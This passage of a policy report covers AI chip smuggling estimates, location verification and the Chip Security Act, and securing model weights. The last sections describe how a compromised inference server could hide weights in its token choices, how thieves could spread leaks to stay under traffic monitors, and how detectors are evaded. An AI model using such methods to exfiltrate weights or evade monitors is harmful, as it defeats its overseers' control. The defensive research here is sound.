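The estimates are close, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and modelled 2025 in a similar way. Epoch AI also based its resale estimate on the CNAS model, including the number of dealers in 2024 and the usual sales per dealer. All three relied on many of the same press reports. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among three separate investigations would be.

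A single new case can also change the results. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Super Micro allegations became public. Another such case may have appeared since. According to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*, The Information has alleged that one network, which it linked to Megaspeed, helped move around 240,000 Nvidia chips into China. Reuters could not verify the report. If the report is right, that network alone helped move more chips than all the cases on Epoch AI's list, which total about 157,000. Researchers would then have to decide whether they had underestimated total smuggling or had only found a larger share of it.

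As a cross-check, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a companion article by another writer, estimated the number of chips in China from demand. It calculated that China would need at least 558,000 H100e to train its models and serve their users. Assuming that only 20% of China's chips are in use at any moment, the total would be 2.8 million H100e, almost exactly the figure ChinaTalk had reached by adding up legal purchases, smuggling, Chinese production and rented computing. The match is weak evidence about smuggling, because assuming 24% instead of 20% would have lowered the total by about as many chips as ChinaTalk thinks were smuggled.

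Chinese companies may get more computing power through remote access to chips in other countries than from smuggled chips. ChinaTalk estimates that they have remote access to about 1 million H100e, which Epoch AI's smuggling figure leaves out.

The estimated growth in smuggling is more reliable than the estimated amount, because an error in the assumed detection rate affects both years in much the same way. Epoch AI's median tripled between 2024 and 2025, and so did the combined CNAS and ChinaTalk series. Most of the increase in Epoch AI's series came from more powerful chips, since the number of chips rose only from 169,000 to 280,000. Legal sales also grew fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so smugglers may have taken only a slightly larger share of new supply. But if reporters and prosecutors got better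 at finding cases, some of the apparent growth in smuggling came from better detection.

### Two customs offices and one border

Customs statistics provide evidence that doesn't depend on journalists identifying smugglers. When goods go from Malaysia to China, both countries should record them, so analysts can compare the two sets of records, known as mirror trade data. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports.

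Smuggling could produce such a gap because an exporter who needs a permit has a reason to misdeclare the goods, while the Chinese importer has less reason to. In October 2026, Malaysian customs seized 30 AI servers declared as electric components at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). The servers had come from one Asian country and were bound for another. If a shipment like that went to China and the importer declared it truthfully, it would be counted as servers only in China's figures.

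Mismatches between export and import figures can also have innocent causes. Import values usually include freight and insurance, which export values leave out. A shipment that leaves in December may arrive in January and be counted in the next year's imports. China may record Malaysia as the origin of a server that Malaysian customs recorded as an export to Singapore, and goods that only pass through a free trade zone may not appear in Malaysia's export figures. As with the chemical declarations that the OPCW compares, a mismatch between annual totals doesn't show which shipment caused it.

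Invoices can mislead in a similar way. Fortune (2025) reports that Singapore accounted for about 18% of Nvidia's revenue by billing address but only 1% or 2% of shipments. An analyst who used the billing figures would wrongly count a large number of chips as missing from Singapore when they had never been shipped there.

Epoch AI calls the Malaysian gap "consistent with" more than $3 billion of smuggling, which leaves room for other explanations. Freight and timing are unlikely to explain why one country's figure is six times the other's over two years. Transit trade is a more plausible alternative to smuggling. An analyst could test it by looking for a similar gap before the export controls began, or in Malaysia's trade with China in goods nobody has a reason to smuggle.

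The dollar gap is also hard to convert into a number of chips. At about $264,000 per server, the price in the air shipment to Shanghai Kezhan, a gap of $3.2 billion would be about 12,000 servers containing 97,000 chips. That is about a fifth of the number Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved by all routes. But the calculation assumes that every missing server was an AI server. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* points out that customs heading 8471 covers everything from laptops and tablets to AI servers. The narrower codes under it help only if traders use them honestly.

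A surge in imports is weaker evidence of missing chips than a mismatch in the figures. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) cites Taiwanese data showing that $6.45 billion of GPUs went to Malaysia in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024. Malaysia was building data centres at the time, so many of those chips could have stayed there.

### Chips that appear by name

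Some researchers work from individual records instead of totals. *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (All Eyes on Wagner, 2025) uses export data to identify six shipments of A100s and H100s to two Chinese companies, worth $642,060 in all. A larger search by C4ADS (2026) found the 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia and the 56 chips in Chinese procurement records. The buyers paid $1.7 million for those 56 chips, or about $30,000 each, and obtained them through companies without credentials.

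These records are most useful for finding routes. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* describes chips that went from Taiwan to Vietnam and then to Hong Kong. Vietnam has chip-testing plants, which are a legitimate reason to send chips there. Two companies dominated the imports into Hong Kong, and one of them traded $8.7 million of chips on one day in March 2025, shortly before US controls tightened. Some expensive shipments had no recorded weight, freight or insurance cost, and had suspiciously round declared values. A customs officer could look for the same signs in new shipments.

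The New York Times' *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America's best AI chips* used trade records to identify a Malaysian manufacturer that had been sending expensive, unlabelled servers to a company in China. The Chinese company has supplied high-performance computers to Chinese universities and state-owned firms. Nvidia replied that it does not support diverted products and that its partners work with it to comply with US export rules.

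Named records are a very poor measure of the scale of smuggling. C4ADS traced about $15 million of chips, while Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips would be worth over $11 billion at $25,000 each. C4ADS warns that its findings almost certainly understate the total, since it counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents and covered just over half a year of procurement. A government could use estimates like Epoch AI's to decide how many investigators to hire or which border to watch, but not to seize a server or charge a company, because they don't identify specific chips or their holders.

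A serial number can link a diverted rack to the customer who received it. On 30 November 2026 Gigabyte announced that it had traced a rack of 72 Blackwell chips found in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte had delivered the rack in late 2025 as a sample unit, with the required export permits and the customer's signed promise not to resell to restricted destinations. Gigabyte did not name the customer, but it has asked the customer for an explanation and says it will stop supplies if it confirms a breach.

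## Checking where a chip is: tests of location and identity

Gigabyte could trace its rack to a customer in Malaysia only after reporters found the serial number in Shanghai. Location verification would let a regulator notice much sooner that a chip might not be where it should be. Most proposals would measure how long the chip takes to answer a message over the internet. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require this or a similar check, was introduced in the US Congress in May 2025 and was close to becoming law by early December 2026.

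### Timing a signed reply

The method relies on attestation, a cryptographic proof by a device of its identity and of the software it runs. The manufacturer puts a secret number, the private key, inside each chip. The chip can sign a message with this key, and anyone who has the matching public key can confirm which chip signed it. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, combines such signatures with timing:

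1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark checks the signature and notes how long the reply took.
4. The landmark converts that time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The number is new each time, so a holder cannot replay an old answer. The landmark does the timing, so the chip's own clock does not matter.

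Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, or 200 km per millisecond. They have to cover the distance twice, so:

greatest distance (km) = round-trip time (milliseconds) × 200 ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 km away. It is usually much closer, because cables do not run straight and the chip needs time to sign. Each millisecond lost in these ways adds 100 km to the limit. An anonymous proposal, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, therefore has each landmark repeat the measurement, typically 20 times, and use the fastest reply. Each landmark's limit defines a circle on the map, and the chip must be inside all of them.

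IAPS gives the example of a Japanese company that installs a chip in Tokyo. The nearest landmark, in Osaka, receives the chip's reply in 9.33 milliseconds, so the chip is within 933 km of it and cannot plausibly be in China. If the company instead resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the reply takes 48.48 milliseconds. The chip could then be up to 4,848 km away, a range that includes much of China, so the regulator has a reason to investigate.

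Some designs have the chip calculate its own position by timing replies from servers around the world. Those servers have to prove their identity too. Scott Best of the chip company Rambus told Semiconductor Engineering (*Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*) that the owner of a private data centre could otherwise imitate the servers and make the chip calculate the wrong position.

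### Why a slow reply proves little

A fast reply shows that the chip is near the landmark, because no signal can travel faster than light. A slow reply is compatible with many places, partly because the holder can delay it. Suppose a chip should be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a landmark in Singapore. A reply in 4 milliseconds puts it within 400 km of the landmark. A reply in 60 milliseconds puts it within 6,000 km, an area that also includes Beijing. Somebody may have moved the chip, or the message may have taken a roundabout route. IAPS found that the average round trip from Seoul took 356 milliseconds to Shanghai and 349 to Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away.

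For this reason, the test works only if the holder must show that the chip is close. IAPS suggests a fixed time limit for replies. A chip that misses the limit may still be in the right place, but the test has not ruled out that it is elsewhere. A holder gains little by deliberately slowing the replies. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) notes that an implausibly wide range of possible locations would itself look suspicious.

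Suppose a data centre in Johor should have 10,000 chips. On a given day, 9,700 answer quickly, 100 answer slowly and 200 do not answer. The 300 unconfirmed chips are a little like MUF, though some may have failed or lost power. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that chips cannot answer during shipping or storage. The boxed equipment that a US official saw at Megaspeed's data centre would not have answered wherever it was.

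Regulators also have to choose between a physical limit that nobody can beat and one that is tight enough to be useful. Internet traffic usually moves much more slowly than light in fibre, so the unsigned proposal has the landmarks measure normal delays between one another and derive a tighter limit from those. IAPS warns that a holder with an unusually fast private line could beat such an estimate and make a chip seem closer than it is. Dorsey (2026) argues in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that attackers can only add delay, which is true of the physical limit but not of an estimate based on ordinary traffic.

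The safest speed to assume is that of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which no radio or laser link can exceed. But honest holders would then fail more often, perhaps in over half of checks, according to IAPS's informal tests. In the Tokyo example, the limit would rise from 933 km to about 1,400 km. Shanghai is roughly 1,360 km from Osaka, so the same honest reply would no longer rule out Shanghai. A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem but add another server to run and protect. Landmarks need protection because an attacker who controls them can falsify the times directly. IAPS cites research in which false reports from a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated location by about 700 km.

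### What the trials measured

Supporters of location verification usually promise an accuracy of 80 to 100 km. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, gives a figure of about 50 miles (80 km). The unsigned proposal cites an experiment in Europe that located computers to within 100 km using 80 landmarks, and one in the United States that did about as well using 450. The American experiment, reported in *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), achieved this accuracy over "a large fraction of the area". Both experiments located ordinary machines on the internet in regions with dense networks, so they are good evidence that the timing works there but weaker evidence about data centres in South-East Asia. Neither experiment involved an AI chip signing a challenge.

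Researchers have demonstrated signed replies on Nvidia's H100. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, they used servers rented from Google as landmarks, which suggests nobody would need to build a new network. Avellar and Grunewald describe this prototype as rudimentary. Neither account gives a measured error.

The most detailed figures for AI chips come from Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They rented chips from cloud companies and timed messages between the host machines and landmarks whose positions were on record:

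| Rented machine | Landmarks that replied | Tightest distance limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A server in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | Ruled out nine distant cities, but not Reykjavik |
| Nvidia V100 | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km of the declared site |
| Nvidia B200 | 169 | 79 km | Within 44 km of the declared site |

In the B200 test, the nearest landmark got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds. At 200 km per millisecond, halved for the round trip, this puts the chip at most 79 km from that landmark. That is a firm limit, while the figure of 44 km is an estimate from combining many landmarks. In Sofia, with fewer landmarks and less direct measurements, the test could not distinguish Bulgaria from Iceland, some 3,700 km away. One of the 169 landmarks in the B200 test had to be discarded because its reply was impossibly fast for its registered position, which was evidently wrong.

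No one in the trial tried to fool the test. The trial also timed the network connection of the machine that held the chip, rather than a reply from the chip itself, and used a separate program to identify the chip. It supports the claim that a good network of landmarks can place a data centre to within tens of kilometres, which is easily enough to tell Malaysia from China. That precision would not be enough to tell Johor from Singapore, just across the water, although US rules treat a move between them as a re-export.

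### If someone copies the key

Timing establishes how far away the signer is, and the signature establishes that the signer has the chip's key. If an attacker extracts the key, a cheap computer in Malaysia can answer every challenge while the chip works in China, and the landmark will accurately measure the computer's location rather than the chip's.

James Petrie, a chip security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the die itself and is very small and difficult to remove. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) cautions that Nvidia did not design this protection to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip, and that specialised laboratory equipment might recover the key. Since every chip has its own key, an attacker would have to repeat the work for each one, which should discourage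 a reseller with a few servers much more than a government with a laboratory and thousands of smuggled chips.

Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by their manufacturing differences instead. In their test, a chip's processing units all try to add to a shared counter at once, and the order in which they succeed differs slightly from chip to chip. Before selling the chip, the manufacturer would record its results for many random starting numbers. A landmark would later ask the chip for its result for one of those numbers. They tried this on 24 rented H200s. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time.

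The method is still far from practical use. If the 1.2% error rate held for 100,000 chips, checking each chip once would produce about 1,200 errors. The researchers also do not yet know whether the fingerprints survive transport, ageing or temperature changes.

Speed is an even harder problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a cheat who ran the program 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of up to 2,900 km. Tee and Happel therefore say that the method needs repeated attempts to break it before anyone relies on it.

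Alpay and Alpay's program uses another physical trait, the time each part of a chip takes to reach different parts of its memory. The pattern barely changed during six hours at full load. The program distinguished two chips perfectly, but they were different products, which are easier to tell apart than two chips of the same model. It also found different memory layouts in the V100, H200 and B200. An inspector could use such a test to detect a weaker chip installed in place of the declared model.

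### Satellites, seals and visits

Satellite positioning is much more precise than timing, accurate to within about 3 metres in good conditions. But data-centre walls block the signals, and a cheat can fake ordinary GPS signals with equipment costing about $200, according to IAPS. Europe's Galileo satellites now offer authenticated signals, which are harder to fake. The unsigned proposal suggests using them at sites close to a restricted country, where the owner would have to install an antenna. The signals would establish only the antenna's position, so the chip would still need a secure link to it.

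A tamper-evident seal on a server would spare an inspector from retesting its chips, but it would not stop someone from moving the whole server with the seal intact. Staff also have to break the seal to make repairs inside the server. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips in which the operator replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year and break a seal nearly every week.

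Inspectors on site can examine hardware that is switched off or has no internet connection. Avellar and Grunewald rate visits as highly effective but expensive, and would reserve them for risky exports. They recommend checking that machines work and asking powered-on chips for a signature, since smugglers have moved serial-number labels to dummies, which cannot produce the signature without the chip's key. Video tours cost less, but the holder might substitute synthetic video, so the inspector should ask staff to do something unexpected during the call.

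An inspector could also pick serial numbers at random and give the holder 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy. Avellar and Grunewald argue that this would add little to the work of replacing failed chips, but the added work depends on how large a loss the inspector wants to catch. If a company has shipped half of its 10,000 chips to China, five requests have a 97% chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 100 are missing, the sampling formula shows that a 95% chance requires 296 requests, more than six times the number of chips the site would normally replace in a year. Return requests are therefore better for finding shell companies than for detecting small thefts.

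Officials need a different kind of device to track chips in transit. SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025) recounts a Reuters report that American authorities had hidden trackers in shipments they considered likely to be diverted. A tracker shows the location of the box or server that contains it, so it can reveal a smuggling route, but it is no use once somebody finds it.

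*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares most of these methods and favours timed replies backed by physical inspections. CSET finds timed replies more robust than other electronic location methods, inventory software, mailed-in chips or video, and cheaper than inspections as the number of chips grows. It also warns that timed replies have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It expects them to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, which is a more modest role than proving where every chip is.

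### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for data centres, can already do part of this work. NVIDIA (2026) announced its general release in May 2026. The customer installs a small program on each server, which reports to Nvidia's cloud on power use, temperature, performance, faults, and whether the chips' built-in software is genuine. The customer also gets an inventory of its chips across all its sites. Nvidia has published the program's code so that customers can inspect it.

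An Nvidia official said in December 2025 that the location feature would use communication delays to servers run by Nvidia, according to TRT World. The strength of the check depends on the chip. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software runs on the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but offers cryptographic attestation only on the last two. This excludes the H100 and H200, the Hopper chips that appear in many of the smuggling cases. The demonstration on H100s suggests that the limit is in Nvidia's product rather than the chips.

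The service was optional at first. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs considered it unlikely to stop smuggling because an operator could decline to take part. In November 2026, Nvidia reportedly began requiring South-East Asian companies to use it if they wanted to become official cloud partners. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia still did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used the software.

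On 30 November Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence software. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software will verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia also promised to visit customers after delivery. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that the company did not disclose how it would enforce the requirement or penalise a customer that refused. Nvidia also gave no timetable.

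The service covers more than 100,000 chips. According to Jensen Huang's figures, Nvidia had shipped some 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips by October 2025, so coverage is about 1.4% of those, and a smaller share once later sales are counted. This slightly overstates the problem, because many of those chips are in American data centres, where smuggling is less of a worry. Coverage should also rise as neoclouds comply. But a buyer who plans to send servers to China will not install the program on them, so the useful signal will be a chip sold by Nvidia that never reports. Finding such chips requires comparing the reports with a complete list of sales.

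CSET recommends that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest. It also recommends that one body be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after the chip changes hands.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of checking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House version with members of both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Avellar and Grunewald report that the vote was unanimous.

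The committee's text gives the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism has to enable reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. It does not have to be a timed reply. U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft from July 2025, lists the options:

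- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic certificates from an American company that keeps secure control of the chips
- timed replies to a trusted landmark
- other methods that Commerce considers reliable enough

Commerce could therefore carry out the act without requiring any chip to answer a challenge. Much would then depend on how strict its audits were. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author disclaims any legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits. The objection is sound, because smugglers have reportedly shown inspectors genuine chips and moved them afterwards. Commerce could address it by requiring in its own rules that audits happen at short notice.

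Lawmakers also changed when a licence holder must report to BIS. The July 2025 draft required a report if the holder received credible information that a chip was somewhere it should not be. The committee's text, which Rehman quotes, requires one whenever the mechanism fails, after a reasonable time for repairs, to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. This suits timed replies much better, because a slow or missing reply is rarely credible evidence that a chip has moved. It will also produce more false alarms, and BIS will need staff to follow them up.

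Commerce would have two years to study stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so they might not arrive until about four years after enactment. The department could also keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip, but would not have to.

The July 2025 draft of the act provides that nothing in it should be read as directing Commerce to require a kill switch (which would let someone disable a chip remotely), geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside an approved area) or location hardware on the chip. This is a little weaker than the ban on kill switches that supporters often claim, because the clause does not stop Nvidia from adding these features or Congress from requiring them later. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, plans a bill next year under which each advanced chip would have to verify a licence before it could connect, according to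 Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill. Eastland reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the act needed and that its text had changed little. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, which Congress has done every year for over half a century. If the bill becomes law in December 2026, the act's first requirements are due by December 2027.

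### Feasibility, cost and back doors

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* similarly argues that real-time tracking cannot work at scale because chips sit inside servers in complicated and often opaque facilities. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Foster's claim that Nvidia representatives told him privately, though never in writing, that they could do it. Nvidia did not confirm his account. Its decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad makes the claim of infeasibility hard to defend. It is still fair to call the method untested across millions of chips whose holders have a reason to cheat.

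Cost is a weaker objection. IAPS first estimated that a few dozen landmarks and less than $1 million would be enough for several years. Later estimates are for 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus up to $1 million to develop the chip software. Even the top annual figure is about the price of 500 H100s. Some engineers told Semiconductor Engineering that they expected huge costs for radio equipment inside the device, which timed replies do not need. The landmark estimates exclude the cost of sending investigators to sites when chips fail to answer.

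Opponents compare the bill with the Clipper Chip, a US government project of the 1990s that would have given officials a way into encrypted communications. China's internet regulator raised a similar suspicion in the summer of 2025, when it questioned Nvidia about "serious security issues" with the H20, Nvidia's chip for China. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's claim that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contain back doors or kill switches.

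The CAIS Action Fund replies that a timed response reveals only a rough location and gives nobody access to the chip's data or control over its work. This is convincing for the basic method, in which the chip just signs a random number. It is less convincing for Fleet Intelligence, which also reports power use and activity. The group concedes that power patterns could reveal when a company is training a model. A customer who accepts location checks might reasonably want them without the other reporting. Geofencing deserves even more suspicion, because anyone who took over the mechanism could switch off chips that were in permitted locations.

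Foreign buyers may distrust the checks even if the engineering is sound, and trade groups warn that some will turn to Huawei or other suppliers. Supporters answer that the United States could safely sell more chips abroad if it could verify where they went, though it has not yet committed to doing so. The July 2025 draft would have Commerce recommend looser export rules for chips with good security mechanisms, but would not oblige the government to adopt them. Location checks might win Nvidia customers in Thailand or Malaysia if they shortened the wait for a licence there. If the wait stayed the same, the checks would give buyers another reason to look elsewhere.

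## Model weights: what an inventory can and cannot show

A thief who copies a weights file leaves every authorised copy in place, so the material balance stays at zero however carefully the developer counts.

The theft can also be quick. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a file of one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A network link of 10 gigabits per second, which is ordinary in a data centre, would carry it in:

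8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 800 seconds

Copying the file takes a little over 13 minutes. A thief who accepts slightly worse answers can first round each weight to half a byte, which halves the file size and the copying time. Unlike stolen plutonium, stolen weights need no conversion before use. A single server with eight H200 chips has enough memory to run a model of this size.

A developer therefore learns less from counting copies than from recording who can reach the file and how much data leaves the building.

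### Copies, custodians and reads

A developer can keep an entry for every authorised copy, giving its location, its purpose, the person responsible for it, and the dates it was made and deleted. It can also log every person and program that opens the file. Software does most of the copying. For example, a service that starts 50 extra servers to meet demand loads the weights 50 times without anyone requesting it. Staff entering those copies by hand would soon fall behind, so the software that starts the servers has to write the entries.

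This kind of ledger is useful for finding careless mistakes. Suppose it lists 400 copies and a search of the company's storage finds 412. The other 12 may be old backups or left over from an experiment, much like the unrecorded vials in the Army's freezers, and each gives a thief another place to steal the weights from. The search would probably miss a copy that a thief had encrypted or split into pieces, and it cannot cover machines that the developer doesn't control.

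Counting reads of the weight file is more informative than counting copies. If the storage system's log shows that it sent out the complete file 53 times in a morning, and the company started only 50 servers, the company has three reads to explain. This discrepancy is the closest thing to a shipper-receiver difference for weights, and unlike a count of copies, it can reveal a theft. But a thief who has taken over one of the 50 servers needs no extra read, because the weights are already in its memory. A thief with an administrator's powers might also delete the log entry, so the log belongs on a separate system where people with access to the weights cannot edit it.

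### Hashes and fingerprints

An inspector can check that a file matches its ledger entry by using a hash, a short number that a program calculates from every bit of the file. The common standard SHA-256 produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size. Two different files practically never have the same hash, so a match identifies an exact copy, and the inspector can compare hashes without seeing the weights.

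Changing a single bit of a weights file gives it an unrelated hash. If a thief rounds the weights, saves them in another format or trains the model for a few more minutes, the new file's hash will not be on any list. Developers also round their own models to make them cheaper to run, so a ledger needs a separate hash for each version.

Fingerprinting methods test whether two models' weights are similar, rather than identical. Training starts from random numbers, and further training usually changes a model's weights only a little, so the weights of two models with a common ancestor remain correlated. Zhu and colleagues, in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), compared 21 openly available models in pairs and correctly identified every related pair. With the simpler version of their test, the tester can set the false alarm rate in advance. Another version is meant to work even if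 a thief rearranges the weights without changing what the model does.

That approach requires the suspect's weights, which a thief will not hand over. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that uses only the models' answers. In trials on more than 600 models, the largest with 4 billion weights, the test identified 80% to 90% of the derived models, and 90% to 95% of the matches it reported were correct. Many of the derived models had been trained further, so ordinary adaptation does not defeat the test. In a search for stolen models, a smaller share of the reported matches would be correct, because genuine cases would be much rarer than in the researchers' sample and unrelated models would still produce false alarms. A thief with plenty of chips could also retrain the model until little resemblance remained.

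In January 2024 someone posted a model called Miqu on the internet, and users noticed that its answers resembled those of models from the French developer Mistral. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a copy of an older model with its weights rounded. Rounding changes a file's hash, so a hash check would not have matched the copy to the original. But he said the copy carried a watermark, which can identify the recipient of a leaked copy, as a number on a secret document does. The watermark helped explain the leak but could not reverse it. If the employee had only run the model privately, users would have had no answers to compare with Mistral's.

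### Keys held in hardware

Encryption can make a copied weight file useless to anyone without the key. The developer stores the weights only in encrypted form, and a key server releases the decryption key to a machine only after the machine has passed an attestation check. The hardware keeps the readable weights inside a protected part of its memory. Recent Nvidia data-centre chips support this under the name confidential computing. The developer can then track keys instead of files, since the number of encrypted copies matters less and each key release leaves a record of the machine that received it.

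This protection depends on the security of the hardware. In October 2025, a team including researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue published an attack called TEE.fail, which used a device costing under $1,000, placed between a server's processor and its memory, to recover secret keys. The team also used these keys to undermine attestation for Nvidia's chips. The attacker needs physical access to the server, so the attack is a greater worry in a rented building abroad than in the developer's own. Once someone has the readable weights, changing the key protects only the copies that are still encrypted.

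### Limiting the data that leaves

The size of a weights file helps the defender somewhat. A developer that cannot stop every intruder can still slow theft by limiting how much data may leave the machines that hold the file. A storage system that only feeds a training cluster has little reason to send data outside, so the limit can be low. At one gigabyte a day, copying out a terabyte over the network would take 1,000 days. The limit does not stop an employee from copying the file to a portable drive, so the developer also needs guards and locked server cabinets.

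Servers that answer customers cannot have such a low cap. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) notes that providers often send and receive hundreds of gigabytes a day. Suppose a site sends an average of 500 gigabytes a day, with a standard deviation of 50, and raises an alarm when traffic is 1.65 standard deviations above average. A thief who adds 10 gigabytes a day increases the daily chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 7%, and has the terabyte after 100 days.

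Adding up the daily figures makes a slow theft easier to detect, as it does with plutonium. If the daily variations are independent, the total over 100 days has a standard deviation of 500 gigabytes, so the stolen terabyte amounts to two standard deviations. A test with the same false alarm rate would then detect the theft about 64% of the time, although by then the thief would have the whole file.

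A thief can also spread the theft across machines. Rinberg and colleagues describe 10,000 compromised servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that is 100 megabytes per server, too little for any sensible per-machine limit to block. The developer has to add up traffic across the fleet quickly, because such a leak can finish before anyone reads the first alarm.

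### Weights hidden in answers

A compromised server could leak a model's weights through its answers, which have to reach customers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at many points several tokens would work equally well. The server could encode the weights in its choices among those tokens, a little at a time, in text that reads normally. Filters that look for long strings of digits or improbable wording catch only clumsy attempts.

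Rinberg and colleagues propose checking answers on a second, isolated server. It receives the same prompt and the same random seed, a number that is supposed to determine every random choice, so the original server, if honest, should have picked the same tokens. Checking an answer is typically three to ten times as fast as writing it, because a model can process a finished text all at once. A mathematical proof that the server ran the model correctly would be stronger evidence, but for a model the size of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 release, computing one takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token.

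Chips do not reproduce their arithmetic exactly, so the outputs of honest servers sometimes differ too. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) reports tests of four models in which 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens differed in honest runs, and 41% to 87% of answers contained at least one difference. These mismatches are the measurement error in this kind of accounting, and a thief can hide a theft in them, much as a plutonium thief can hide one in material unaccounted for (MUF).

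On a model with 30 billion weights, the 2025 method limited a thief to less than 0.5% of the traffic. If a provider sends a terabyte of answers a day, the thief could take at most 5 gigabytes a day, so stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of one. By then the developer may have noticed the intrusion, or the model may be out of date. The paper gives the false alarm rate as 1% in its abstract and 0.01% in its introduction.

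Even the lower error rate, 0.01%, would produce about seven false alarms in a run of 250 answers if it applies to each token, since answers of about 280 tokens each total 70,000 tokens. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set the 2025 detector to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, it raised a false alarm in nearly every run of 250 honest answers and missed the simpler kind of attack completely. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine results over time, so this tested one way of using their detector, not necessarily the best one.

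The newer method accumulates evidence over whole answers and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1%, however long monitoring continues. It caught the simpler attack in every trial, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and never raised an alarm on honest traffic. It did less well against an attacker who knew the random seed and so could imitate the honest mismatches. It caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token every time with one model, but never caught a leak of 0.030 bits per token within 250 answers with another, because that model's honest runs were noisier.

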